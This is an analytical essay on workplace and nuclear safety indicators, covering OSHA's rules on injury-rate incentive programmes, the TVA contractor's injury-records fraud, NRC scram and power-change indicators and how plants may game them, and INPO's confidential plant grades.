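From 2009, OSHA's inspectors compared employers' injury logs with medical records and interviewed workers, managers and first-aid staff. By October 2011 they had inspected 264 worksites, and almost half had errors that would have changed the rate OSHA used to select sites for inspection. The most common errors were fairly minor, such as a wrong number of days off. Three-quarters of the sites had an incentive programme, a disciplinary policy or post-injury testing, about the same share as manufacturers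 in general, so the audits do not link the errors to incentives.

A 2013 analysis of the same audit programme, which OSHA (2016) cites in the preamble to a later rule, gives stronger evidence about punishment. At the surveyed workplaces that disciplined people over injuries, about half of the workers said the policy deterred reporting. These were workers' opinions about discipline rather than bonuses, and OSHA had not chosen the sites to be nationally representative.

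Alison Morantz and Alexandre Mas (2008) found that injury claims fell substantially when a large retail chain tested workers for drugs after accidents. At least part of the drop seemed to occur because workers were less willing to report injuries. GAO notes that the effect appeared in relatively minor injuries that are easy to hide. If testing had only made workers more careful, serious injuries should have fallen too. The study supports the claim that workers report less when reporting could have bad consequences for them, although it does not involve a bonus.

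GAO concluded that how managers treat safety matters more than any single programme. Of 21 studies of safety culture, 16 found that a good culture improved behaviour, injury rates or reporting. Three of the four that examined reporting found more of it in workplaces with a good culture, although two of those three shared an author. A rate-based bonus may do little harm where workers already trust their managers.

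### The fraud at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, runs three nuclear plants in Tennessee and Alabama. Stone & Webster Construction, a subsidiary of the Shaw Group, maintained them under a contract that took effect in September 2002. According to the appeal ruling in *USA v. Walter Cardin* (Alarcón, 2014), Stone & Webster received extra payments for meeting certain goals, including a safety goal of keeping its recordable and lost-time injuries at each plant below set levels.

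Walter Cardin joined the company in March 2003 as medical case manager at the Browns Ferry plant, and later covered the other two plants. He treated injured workers, wrote up their injuries and recommended how the company should classify them, so he was also the first to judge whether an injury would count against the bonus.

Prosecutors presented evidence on more than 80 injuries, including broken bones, torn ligaments, hernias and damaged backs and knees. ISHN's *Contractor falsified safety, health records in order to collect bonuses* (2012) reports that when an injury threatened the bonus, Cardin classified it as not recordable, not work-related or not serious enough to cost working time. He also misrepresented or lied about how injuries had happened and how bad they were, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee (*Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At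 TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced*). Some workers testified that the fraud had delayed their medical treatment or denied them proper care.

The false rates earned Stone & Webster more than $2.5 million in bonuses. OSHA cited the company in 2007 over its records and referred the matter to the Justice Department. In December 2008 the company agreed to a settlement, which the department announced the following month. ENR's *Shaw Group To Pay $6 Million For Unit's Improper Records* gives the sum as $6.2 million, and prosecutors later described the repayment as twice the improper bonuses. The company also accepted two years of monitoring by TVA's inspector general but admitted no wrongdoing.

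Cardin went on trial in 2012. The government called almost 40 injured workers and presented evidence about almost 40 more. Cardin testified that he had only followed company procedure and that superiors, including a safety director who could overrule him, were responsible for the errors. He also denied knowing that bonuses depended on his classifications, but investigators had found emails and papers in his desk that linked the two. The jury convicted him on eight counts of major fraud. In April 2013 the judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison, partly because he had given false testimony.

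On appeal, Cardin conceded that nearly all the injuries were recordable but called the errors honest mistakes, many of them systemic. He also argued he had gained no direct financial benefit. Alarcón and two other judges upheld his conviction and sentence. The bonuses had gone to his employer, so a rule against personal bonuses for safety staff would not have removed the motive. If Cardin's description of a three-stage review was accurate, dozens of false classifications also passed the later stages.

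TVA's investigators spent six years on the fraud, obtained more than 500,000 documents and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. One prosecution is little evidence of how often such fraud occurs, but an ordinary reader of an injury log would be unlikely to notice it, because the investigators had to compare the log with medical records and with what the injured workers remembered.

### The Texas City refinery

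An injury rate can mislead even when an employer records every injury. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. GAO notes that the refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. An independent panel found in 2007 that workers there feared reprisals for reporting potentially risky conditions.

These facts do not establish that the bonuses contributed to the explosion, since the fear could have had other causes. But a recordable injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because it mostly counts individual mishaps such as falls, cuts and strains. Preventing those requires different work from keeping flammable liquids inside pipes and tanks. A refinery could earn an injury bonus honestly while its equipment deteriorated, and managers who took the low rate as a sign of general safety would have less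 reason to check the equipment.

### Federal rules and the employers' defence

OSHA first acted against rate-based rewards in June 2011, when it barred them at the model workplaces in its Voluntary Protection Programs. Officials in one region estimated that almost 20% of their members had reward programmes that broke the new policy. OSHA extended the ban to a similar scheme for small employers in 2013.

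For everyone else, OSHA relied on an existing law against retaliation. In *Employer Safety Incentive and Disincentive Policies and Practices*, Fairfax (2012), a senior OSHA official, told the agency's regional offices in March that withholding a prize from someone who reported an injury could count as unlawful discrimination. The test was whether losing the prize might have dissuaded a reasonable worker from reporting, so the size of the prize mattered. He warned particularly about prizes that a whole team could lose, and said that linking managers' bonuses to injury rates could make retaliation more likely. He recommended small rewards for taking part in safety work, such as T-shirts for committee members.

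The law had a serious weakness, because OSHA could act only if the worker complained within 30 days. In May 2016, OSHA issued a rule that allowed inspectors to cite an employer without a complaint. If an employer had denied a group its bonus because somebody reported an injury, OSHA could require it to change the scheme and pay the bonus retrospectively. The agency warned that badly structured programmes could discourage reporting "without improving workplace safety", in a passage quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site.

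The same rule also required many employers to send their injury data to OSHA electronically, and the agency planned to publish figures for individual workplaces. Employers objected that the public would misread the figures. The National Association of Home Builders predicted that companies would shift resources from safety work towards past injury figures and put less detail on their forms. OSHA replied that it knew of no damage to reputations from similar publications, including 15 years of injury data for individual mines. It also expected firms to use the figures to distinguish themselves from competitors. These two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if firms can use the figures to win business, a firm with poor figures could presumably lose it.

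Eight industry groups sued in July 2016. Safety+Health's *Dec. 1 enforcement deadline for recordkeeping anti-retaliation provisions remains on track* reports their argument that the rule unlawfully banned or limited incentive programmes and drug tests after accidents. In November, a federal judge in Texas refused to block the rule while the case continued.

OSHA then moved towards the employers' position. In October 2018 its acting head of enforcement wrote in *Clarification of OSHA’s Position on Workplace Safety Incentive Programs* (Stille, 2018) that the 2016 rule did not prohibit incentive programmes, and that many employers used them to promote safety. Under the memo, an employer may withhold a prize because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to make workers feel free to report. A written promise not to retaliate may not be enough when the prize is large. Stille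 suggested adding rewards for spotting hazards, training on the right to report, and an accurate way to evaluate workers' willingness to report. The incentive industry welcomed the memo, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification* (2018).

Employers can fairly say that research has not shown incentive programmes in general to cause under-reporting, and that many of the prizes are small. This is a good defence of behaviour-based programmes, but a much weaker one of large rewards tied to the injury count, because rate-based programmes create an obvious temptation to under-report and there is little evidence that they bring benefits. The 2018 precautions are also open to gaming. An employer can hold the training and reward a few hazard reports while keeping a bonus that workers can lose by reporting an injury. The employer may also run the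 survey meant to check whether workers feel free to report, and has a reason to want a reassuring answer.

The 2018 memo appears to remain OSHA's position in 2026. OSHA still posts it without an archive notice, while one of the agency's websites marks the 2012 memo as a historical document that may no longer represent policy. OSHA revised the Voluntary Protection Programs in June 2026, but they still recognise workplaces with strong safety programmes and low injury rates, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA updates VPP policy* (2026).

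## Counting reactor shutdowns as a public safety indicator

Network Rail's managers and Walter Cardin could keep injuries out of the figures because few outsiders saw the injuries. A scram, the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor, is much harder to hide because the plant stops generating power and its owner must report the event to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC publishes a scram rate for every American power reactor and inspects a plant more heavily if the rate gets too high. But a scram is the right response to many kinds of trouble, so penalizing scrams could make operators slower to shut down a reactor that needs it.

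### A warning sign and a safety action

A scram drives control rods into the reactor core and stops the nuclear chain reaction within seconds. The protection system does this automatically when a reading such as water level passes a set limit, and operators can also do it by hand. The core keeps producing heat afterwards, so the cooling systems must keep running.

An unplanned scram usually means that equipment has failed or somebody has made a mistake. The abrupt shutdown also puts demands on the plant, even when a false alarm caused it. In a letter of October 1989, the NRC (1989) counted 43 false signals since January 1984 that had led to shutdowns complicated by equipment failures or staff errors.

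The same letter describes a case where operators' willingness to act mattered a great deal. On 25 February 1983, operators at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey saw low water in a steam generator and scrammed the reactor by hand. Investigators found that the automatic system had failed to shut the reactor down. It had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because the plant had not properly reviewed that day's manual scram.

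### From a count to a colour

The current indicator dates from April 2000, when the NRC launched its Reactor Oversight Process. Plant owners send in data every quarter. They do so voluntarily, but all of them take part, according to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000). The formula, as the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives it, is

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ critical hours in the same four quarters

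A reactor is critical while it sustains a chain reaction, and 7,000 hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. Manual and automatic scrams count equally. If a reactor was critical for 8,000 hours over the past four quarters, three scrams give a rate of 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 2.6, which is green. A fourth raises the rate to 3.5, which is over the limit of 3.0 and turns the indicator white.

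| Colour | Scram rate | Scrams in 8,000 critical hours | Basis for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3.0 | 0–3 | None |
| White | Above 3.0 | 4–6 | About 95% of plants had stayed below it |
| Yellow | Above 6.0 | 7–28 | Estimated risk of core damage rises by 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Red | Above 25.0 | 29 or more | Estimated risk of core damage rises by 1 in 10,000 a year |

The limits put the most pressure on the scram that would push a reactor's rate over the threshold. A reactor that runs for at least 7,000 hours can have three scrams without changing colour, but a fourth always turns it white, because even a full year of operation leaves the rate above 3.0. A reactor that was shut down for much of the year can turn white after fewer scrams. With 6,500 critical hours, three scrams give a rate of 3.2. The NRC does not calculate a rate below 2,400 critical hours, where a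 single scram could cross the limit.

*The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, a 2011 review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, explains how a change of colour affects a reactor's oversight. The NRC combines the indicators with its inspectors' findings and places each reactor in one of five columns. Reactors in the first column get only routine inspections. One white result is enough to move a reactor to the second column, where inspections increase, and the NRC shuts down any reactor that reaches the fifth. Colours can also matter to investors. In a comment reproduced in the NRC's *Consolidated Response to the 2004 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey*, New Jersey's environmental agency complained that shareholders were the reason owners worried too much about staying green.

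The indicators seldom change colour. UCS cites a 2006 GAO investigation that found them green more than 99% of the time. Nearly every plant reported the best result, so the colours no longer separated good plants from bad ones. Inspectors' findings therefore accounted for most movements of reactors between columns. In its response to the 2004 survey, the NRC conceded that indicators that were green everywhere were of doubtful value, and that the programme had not identified poor performers as early as it had hoped.

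An accurate green rating can also mislead. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. A month later, the NRC presented its assessment of the preceding year, which according to UCS placed Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country. UCS mainly blames too little inspection, but a scram rate could not have helped much in detecting the problem either, since a vessel can corrode for years without causing a shutdown.

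### INPO's warning and the NRC's reply

The fear that counting scrams could be dangerous is older than the coloured indicators. It came mainly from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry created to assess its own plants and which rates them confidentially. Even so, in 1985 INPO asked every plant to set goals for several indicators, including automatic scrams, and it wanted plants to compete with each other. Automatic scrams per reactor fell by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988.

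The NRC and INPO soon argued about which events to count. In 1984 an NRC official announced that scrams had risen from 5.5 per plant to 6.5, although INPO had just reported a fall. INPO traced the difference to manual scrams, start-up tests and other events that the official's figure included.

INPO's president, Zack Pate, complained in 1985 that the NRC was pressing plants to reduce scrams. He made his fullest statement in a letter of 8 September 1989, which Taylor (1989) gave to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. Pate warned that if staff came to see every scram as a black mark, an operator might hesitate to start one, or a technician might adjust an instrument in an unsafe direction. Sooner or later, he wrote, a reactor would need a scram and not get one. He compared the NRC's approach to an aviation regulator pressing pilots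 to take off on time.

Pate had better evidence that the NRC was pressing plants to reduce scrams than that this pressure made operators delay them. INPO had read 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams or the scram rate, often with praise for a reduction or a call for one. Pate also said that operators had been slow to scram reactors manually in several events since early 1988. He admitted that nobody could directly attribute these delays to the NRC, but pointed out that it had emphasised scram trends at most of the plants involved. That overlap proves little, because the NRC discussed scrams in most of its assessments.

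INPO also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted indicators to remain a tool for plant managers. The letter asked the NRC to adopt INPO's own set and stop developing others. If the NRC's attention could make an operator hesitate, a goal set by the operator's own company at INPO's request could do the same. In its reply of 27 October, the NRC cited a cover article in an industry training journal, "Stopping Scrams", about a plant that had won an award for reducing them.

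The NRC said it knew of no case in which a plant had acted unsafely because of how the agency used indicators. It promised its staff clearer guidance but, with good reason after Salem, refused to stop examining manual scrams. However, it had left them out of its formal indicator so that operators would not hesitate to use them.

Leaving manual scrams out of the count allowed a different kind of gaming. If only automatic scrams count, operators who see the reactor heading for one can press the button first, and the event disappears from the indicator. The number of dangerous events could then stay the same or rise while the scram count fell. The NRC had seen one possible instance of this. An early manual scram may be perfectly safe, so the main harm would be a misleading indicator. Counting manual scrams prevents this distortion but gives operators a reason to delay shutting down the reactor,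 which is more dangerous.

The exchange contains better evidence of gaming for a different measure, the backlog of maintenance jobs. An NRC regional office had pressed one plant to reduce its backlog, and staff there became reluctant to request new jobs. An exceptionally large share of the defects that INPO's visiting team spotted were missing from the plant's system. The NRC blamed the plant for reacting badly, but its own analysts had independently found that plants were manipulating measures of this kind, especially where they had goals to meet and were being compared with each other. The NRC had already decided against using the backlog to compare plants across the industry.

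Staff can hold back a maintenance request much more easily than a scram. They can leave a worn valve off the list for weeks without anyone outside the plant noticing, whereas operators may have only minutes to scram a reactor that needs it, and automatic protection will usually act if they do not. The backlog case makes Pate's general point about indicators more believable, but it does not show that the point applied to scrams.

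### The search for a safer definition

The indicator that the NRC introduced in 2000 included manual scrams after all. Industry managers objected again at a meeting that March, a few days before the launch, and proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. The new term covered any unplanned shutdown that took the reactor out of operation within 15 minutes of the first step to slow the chain reaction, whatever method the operators used. The proposal also replaced scrams with these shutdowns in a companion indicator, which counted events in which a plant also lost its normal means of removing heat.

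Owners volunteered 21 reactors for a six-month pilot test, which began in October 2000. The NRC set five criteria in advance:

- how far the old and new counts differed;
- whether the two heat-removal indicators gave comparable data, and matched the rate that earlier research would predict;
- whether plants could report the new data accurately without much clarification;
- whether the new definitions reduced the risk of unintended consequences without creating others;
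- whether the reporting burden stayed about the same.

According to the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002), the pilot reactors reported the same eight scrams under both definitions. Eight scrams were too few to show whether the new definition would occasionally miss one, so NRC staff also reviewed all 92 scrams the industry had reported in 2000 before the pilot. They judged that the new definition would probably have missed 13 of them, or 14%. A simple clarification would have captured six of these, but a working group of NRC and industry staff could not find effective wording for the other seven.

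The test of the heat removal indicator was more useful. Earlier research suggested that the pilot reactors should have had about 2.4 losses of normal heat removal in six months. They reported two under the revised wording and none under the existing guidance, although both events should have counted under either. The NRC therefore kept the old indicators but improved the definition of a loss of normal heat removal.

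The NRC concluded that the replacement did not solve the problem of unintended consequences and would probably make it worse. Changing the name would not help because an operator who shut the reactor down quickly would still add one to the count.

The pilot could not have measured hesitation, because operators had no reason to behave differently. The NRC still judged the pilot reactors by the old indicators and set no limits for the new ones. The test therefore compared two ways of counting the same behaviour, and the NRC relied on judgement for the fourth criterion.

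Neither the 1989 exchange nor the pilot showed that the indicator had caused the feared hesitation. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because a delay of a minute or two has many possible explanations and operators are unlikely to volunteer that they were thinking about the indicator's colour. A better test would be whether operators are slower to scram by hand when their reactor is close to the limit, with three scrams already in the past year. Few reactors get that close, which makes the test difficult but also means that few operators ever face the temptation to delay. INPO could still reasonably argue for caution without proof, since the harm from one missed scram might outweigh all the benefits of publishing the rate.

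### The 72-hour boundary

Owners also have little room to under-report scrams, because the NRC's *Inspection Manual* tells inspectors to compare the reported number with the plant's separate event reports and to check the critical hours. Disputes tend to be about which scrams count. In June 2007, one plant shut down to repair a valve problem it had found 18 days earlier, and completed the shutdown with a manual scram from about 23% power. In a query to the NRC, the plant explained that it had not counted the scram because it was a planned step in a normal procedure.

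A companion indicator counts unplanned changes in power of more than 20% of a reactor's full output, again per 7,000 critical hours, and turns white above 6. A change is unplanned if it begins less than 72 hours after staff discover the problem that led to it. Suppose staff find a leaking pump at 9 a.m. on Monday and need to cut power to half to repair it. The reduction counts if they start on Wednesday, but not if they wait until Thursday afternoon.

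The industry chose three days as a reasonable time to brief the crews, check for spare parts and schedule the work. The rule is meant to distinguish plants that manage their repairs from plants that react to one problem after another. But it also rewards a plant for running with a fault until the three days have passed, and the NRC raised this possibility within weeks of the launch. *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000) includes the industry's response.

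The NRC had asked the industry to consider counting every large power change, planned or not, and raising the limit to compensate. That would have removed the reward for waiting. The industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), collected figures from about half the industry for 1996 to 1998 and argued against the idea. Boiling-water reactors averaged about 28 large power changes over the period and pressurised-water reactors about 12, largely because of differences in design. About half of the changes at boiling-water reactors and a third at pressurised-water reactors were for legitimate purposes such as required tests. A single limit would have penalised some plants for their reactor type. Industry representatives also feared that, under either version of the indicator, plants might skip useful maintenance to keep the count down.

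These are good reasons for keeping the distinction between planned and unplanned changes. NEI's further claim, that there was "no firm evidence" of plants managing the indicator, was much weaker. The new system had been running for about ten weeks, and the figures came from years when the NRC did not give the count a colour rating. Detecting gaming would require knowing how long each plant waited between finding a problem and reducing power. If plants were timing their reductions, unusually many would start shortly after the 72nd hour and unusually few shortly before it.

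The most specific allegation concerns the other boundary, the 20% change in power. In its comments on the 2004 survey, UCS accused the owner of Salem 1 of repeatedly lowering the reactor to just above 80% power so that recurring equipment problems were never counted. The NRC neither confirmed nor rejected the charge, but said it would clarify the 20% minimum and the 72-hour rule. UCS also complained that a plant could avoid a count by getting the NRC's permission to keep running past a repair deadline, while a plant that obeyed the deadline was marked down. The NRC agreed to consider counting the power reductions that plants had avoided through such permissions.

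NEI told the same survey that unplanned power changes had fallen by 48% since the programme began. An alliance of plant operators said that the indicators plants controlled most had improved most, and gave this one as an example. Both took this as a sign that the programme worked. But an indicator that plants can easily control is also easy to game, and better maintenance and careful timing of power reductions would both produce the same fall. The claim that plants time their reductions is still based on their incentive to do so, not on a documented instance.

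Plants sometimes manipulate the published indicators. UCS accused FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, of running extra tests of its emergency sirens after some had failed, so that the passes would keep the siren indicator green. The NRC responded that in 2004 it first used a procedure for rejecting a plant's data. Its inspectors had found that the owner took improper steps that affected the result, and the NRC turned the indicator white. The response does not name the plant.

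### Which scrams are complicated

The heat-removal indicator from the pilot was the NRC's first attempt to separate routine scrams from those that leave operators with a second problem to solve. After a normal shutdown, steam carries the remaining heat to a condenser, and the main feedwater pumps return the water. The indicator counted scrams in which the plant lost that path.

NEI objected in 2004 that this could distract operators during an emergency. Their procedures required them to concentrate on the backup pumps, which are safety equipment, but the indicator depended on the main pumps, which are not. The indicator could also count against a plant if operators deliberately closed the main steam valves when little heat remained, which NEI considered entirely appropriate. This was a more specific version of INPO's earlier argument that an indicator could penalise a sound decision. NEI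 again gave no example of an operator who had made a worse decision because of the indicator.

In July 2007 the NRC replaced the indicator with "unplanned scrams with complications". Plants now answer six questions in a flow chart, including whether the control rods worked properly, whether emergency power was available and whether the main feedwater system remained usable. A reactor is rated white if it has more than one complicated scram in four quarters. The NRC checked the new definition against earlier events. Where there was enough information to tell, the definition covered every scram that the agency had classed as a possible precursor to an accident or had sent a special team to inspect.

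Arguments continued after the flow chart was introduced. Owners who are unsure whether an event counts can put a question to a joint group of NRC and industry staff, which tries to settle it by consensus. UCS alleged in 2004 that owners used such questions to stall when an indicator was about to change colour. The NRC said the four grey boxes that UCS had noticed were not a sign of stalling, because they belonged to older reactors with an unusual cooling system, but it admitted that the process had often been slow. The NRC's list of later questions includes a 2019 scram at the River Bend plant in Louisiana and the treatment of the AP1000, a newer design that can cool itself without pumps. According to an NRC meeting summary, the plant operator Southern Nuclear asked in 2025 for different criteria for AP1000 reactors.

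In April 2026 NEI proposed dropping the indicator for complicated scrams. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues on NEI's behalf that the general scram rate already includes every complicated scram and that each one already triggers an inspection. Riti adds that the indicator's limit is not based on calculated risk, and that four of the eight questions owners had submitted about all the indicators since 2022 concerned this one. Riti also cites a recent law and an executive order that direct the NRC to cut duplication and unnecessary burdens.

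The complaint about differences in reactor design is reasonable, but eight questions in about four years is a light burden. The two indicators can also give different colours. A reactor with 8,000 critical hours and two scrams in a year, both complicated, has a general scram rate of 1.75, which is well within green, but it is white on the indicator that NEI wants to abolish. Without that indicator, it would be rated the same as a reactor that had two false alarms and restarted without difficulty.

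The NRC first took up the paper at one of its regular public meetings on reactor oversight, along with a second NEI proposal to drop the indicators for backup safety systems. The NRC's summary lists both. NEI asked for a decision through the agency's formal process for changing indicators, the same kind of review that led the NRC to reject the industry's replacement in 2002.

NEI's best argument is that inspectors will examine a complicated scram whatever colour the indicator shows. That protection depends on how thoroughly they can examine it. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for a leaner oversight process, which together with other recent and proposed changes will cut routine inspection hours by 38%.

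## Confidential ratings of nuclear plants

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the operators' own body, gives American nuclear plants a confidential grade in addition to the NRC's public colours. Its president warned in 1989 that counting scrams could make operators hesitate. INPO's teams spend weeks studying a plant and judge its safety culture at first hand. INPO maintains that staff would speak to them less frankly if the results were public.

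### How INPO evaluates a plant

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling quotes the book in its 2011 report, when it considers whether oil companies should copy INPO. Rees found that officials remembered each utility as having been an "island unto itself" before the accident. The accident persuaded them that one badly run plant could endanger the whole industry, which gave every company an interest in how the others behaved.

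All American operators belong to INPO and fund it through dues. It has about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These figures come from INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. When the oil spill commission described the process, a team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing up and reviewing the results. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews,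 usually by 18 to 25 people, with visits by smaller teams whose size depends on the plant's record.

The team looks at safety culture throughout the visit and discusses it with the company's chief executive at the end. INPO concedes that some of what the team tells the chief executive is subjective and "often intuitive", and says the aim is to catch problems before they affect results. The plant also gets an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. The grade is a judgement about the whole plant, so it does not rate safety culture separately.

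### Who sees the grade, and what depends on it

Each year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, according to the oil spill commission. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. At a dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with the top grade, 1, and a former utility executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

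The grade also affects the cost of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry mutual that covers damage to the plants, charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. At the time of the commission's report, the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office but received no copies. On the instructions of INPO's members, INPO now makes copies of its evaluation reports available to the insurer.

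The commission believed that only chief executives and site managers learned the results. But Bradshaw (2021), a union official, told members in an online update in May that the Nine Mile Point plant in New York was "currently graded as an INPO 2 plant", with hopes of a 1. Staff who know their plant's grade and want a better one have some reason to present the plant well to the next evaluation team.

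The grade is therefore secret from the public but has consequences for the people who run the plant. If secrecy protects honesty, the reason cannot be that the grade has no consequences.

### The argument that secrecy protects candour

INPO's case, with its unstated steps filled in, runs like this:

1. People who work at a plant know about weaknesses that its records show late or not at all.
2. They will describe those weaknesses frankly only if they expect INPO to use the information privately and constructively.
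3. Publication would destroy that expectation, because outsiders would use the reports for other purposes, such as lawsuits.
4. INPO can make a badly run plant improve without public pressure.

Workers can know about weaknesses that are missing from the records, as shown by the unreported injuries at Network Rail and the defects that staff at one nuclear plant left off its maintenance backlog.

The evidence that candour depends on confidentiality is weaker. It comes largely from a lawsuit over INPO reports, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, in which the federal trial court in Washington summarised the testimony in 1990. Witnesses from both the NRC and INPO insisted that confidentiality was indispensable to the quality of the reports. They were experienced nuclear professionals, but they held responsible positions and were mostly predicting how other people would behave. In 1991 a panel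 of appeal judges asked for testimony from "working-level employees" about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk. The full appeals court then changed the legal test, which made that testimony unnecessary.

Keeping a report from the public also does little to reassure a technician who is afraid of a supervisor, because INPO's reports go to the plant's management. Network Rail's workers were likewise afraid of their own employer. Confidentiality probably does more to make managers candid, since they might otherwise steer visitors away from anything embarrassing.

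INPO could publish only the grade without revealing who said what. The strongest objection is that a public grade would give managers more reason to coach their staff before a visit. This is plausible, but the risk comes from attaching consequences to the grade, and INPO has already accepted some of it by letting the grade affect insurance premiums.

The best evidence that INPO can force a plant to improve comes from Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which arranged more inspections and sent letters setting out its concerns. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO later condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission treats this as the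 moment when INPO proved its power, but more than two years of private pressure had not fixed the plant, and a public regulator had to close it.

### Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC

INPO shares some of its reports with the NRC on condition that the agency keeps them private. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested a set of them under the Freedom of Information Act. These reports analysed equipment failures and other events, drawing on candid comments from plant workers. They were not plant evaluations and contained no grades. The NRC refused the request, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

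A 1974 precedent defined such information as confidential if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The NRC had trouble meeting the first condition because it could order plant owners to hand over the reports. INPO replied that it would fight any such order.

After eight years of litigation, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992). The court kept the old test for information that companies must provide, but for information they volunteer, it asked only whether the supplier would customarily keep it from the public. The majority thought it common sense that companies would stop cooperating with an agency that broke their confidence. The Supreme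 Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, as the Department of Justice noted.

The campaigners objected that agencies and companies could now collude to keep information secret, with the agency accepting voluntary reports when it had the power to demand them. They alleged that the NRC had done this by dropping a plan for much wider mandatory reporting once INPO offered a voluntary system. The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether this was true, but said the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

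Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that the new test let companies make information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. No judge would ask whether the custom was reasonable. This is a serious weakness if secrecy is meant to serve safety, because the test protects information whether or not keeping it secret is useful.

The law has since moved further towards secrecy. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about grocery stores' income from food stamps, the Supreme Court rejected the requirement to prove substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. INPO's reports easily meet this test, which can also protect information that companies had to submit.

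Secrecy has kept people living near nuclear plants from learning of some safety problems that plant operators knew about. GAO found in 1991 that on about 12 occasions in two years the NRC had issued no public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry.

### Are peers too lenient?

Outsiders cannot read the evaluations, so they cannot tell whether INPO grades fairly. The NRC provides a partial check. Its staff may observe an evaluation if the plant agrees, and INPO has promised to make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that INPO finds. But the NRC does not certify the grades, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. Inspectors borrowed from other utilities have another reason to be tactful, because colleagues of the people they criticise may later inspect their own plant.

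INPO's grades nevertheless separated plants better than the NRC's public ones have. Around 2010, according to the oil spill commission, about 40% of sites had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15%, or roughly seven to ten of the 66 sites, had a 3 or 4. By contrast, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020) reports that every NRC performance indicator was green at the end of 2019 and every plant was in the top category. Davies's *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (2026) reports that the NRC placed five of 95 reactors in its second category for 2025.

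The INPO and NRC ratings compared here come from different years and use different standards. INPO measures plants against excellence and the NRC against an acceptable level of safety, so INPO should find more to criticise. The wide spread of INPO's grades is evidence against the suspicion that peers give every plant top marks, although the grades could still be wrong.

INPO wrote in 2025 that the number of plants in its lower categories had fallen substantially. Plants may have improved, inspectors may have become more lenient, or managers may have learned what inspectors like to see. Better equipment reliability and fewer unplanned shutdowns over the same period suggest that plants improved, but the ratings alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

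Government raters can be lenient too. Lochbaum (2016), in *Reactor Oversight Process*, recalls that in the 1970s the NRC graded reactors A, B or C, with C meaning acceptable. Three Mile Island had B's shortly before its meltdown. The next system used 1, 2 and 3, and the lowest grade, 3, again meant acceptable. While it was in force, more than three dozen reactors each had to stay shut for over a year while workers corrected accumulated safety problems. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, is a critic of the NRC, but these ratings failed even though the NRC did not depend on its peers for money or staff.

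### What the ratings missed at Davis-Besse

The hole found in Davis-Besse's reactor vessel lid in 2002 is a hard test for both systems. Leaking coolant containing boric acid had eaten through the steel. The damage had probably built up over several years, long enough for INPO to have visited at least once.

The NRC's favourable assessment of Davis-Besse was public, but INPO does not publish its grades, so there is no comparable record of how its inspectors had rated the plant. A good grade would mean that experienced peers had missed a serious problem or dismissed signs of it, which would call for better inspection. If they had instead given a poor grade, they had recognised that the plant was badly run but private pressure had failed to change it in time, and stronger consequences would be needed. Outsiders cannot tell which remedy to ask for without knowing the grade.

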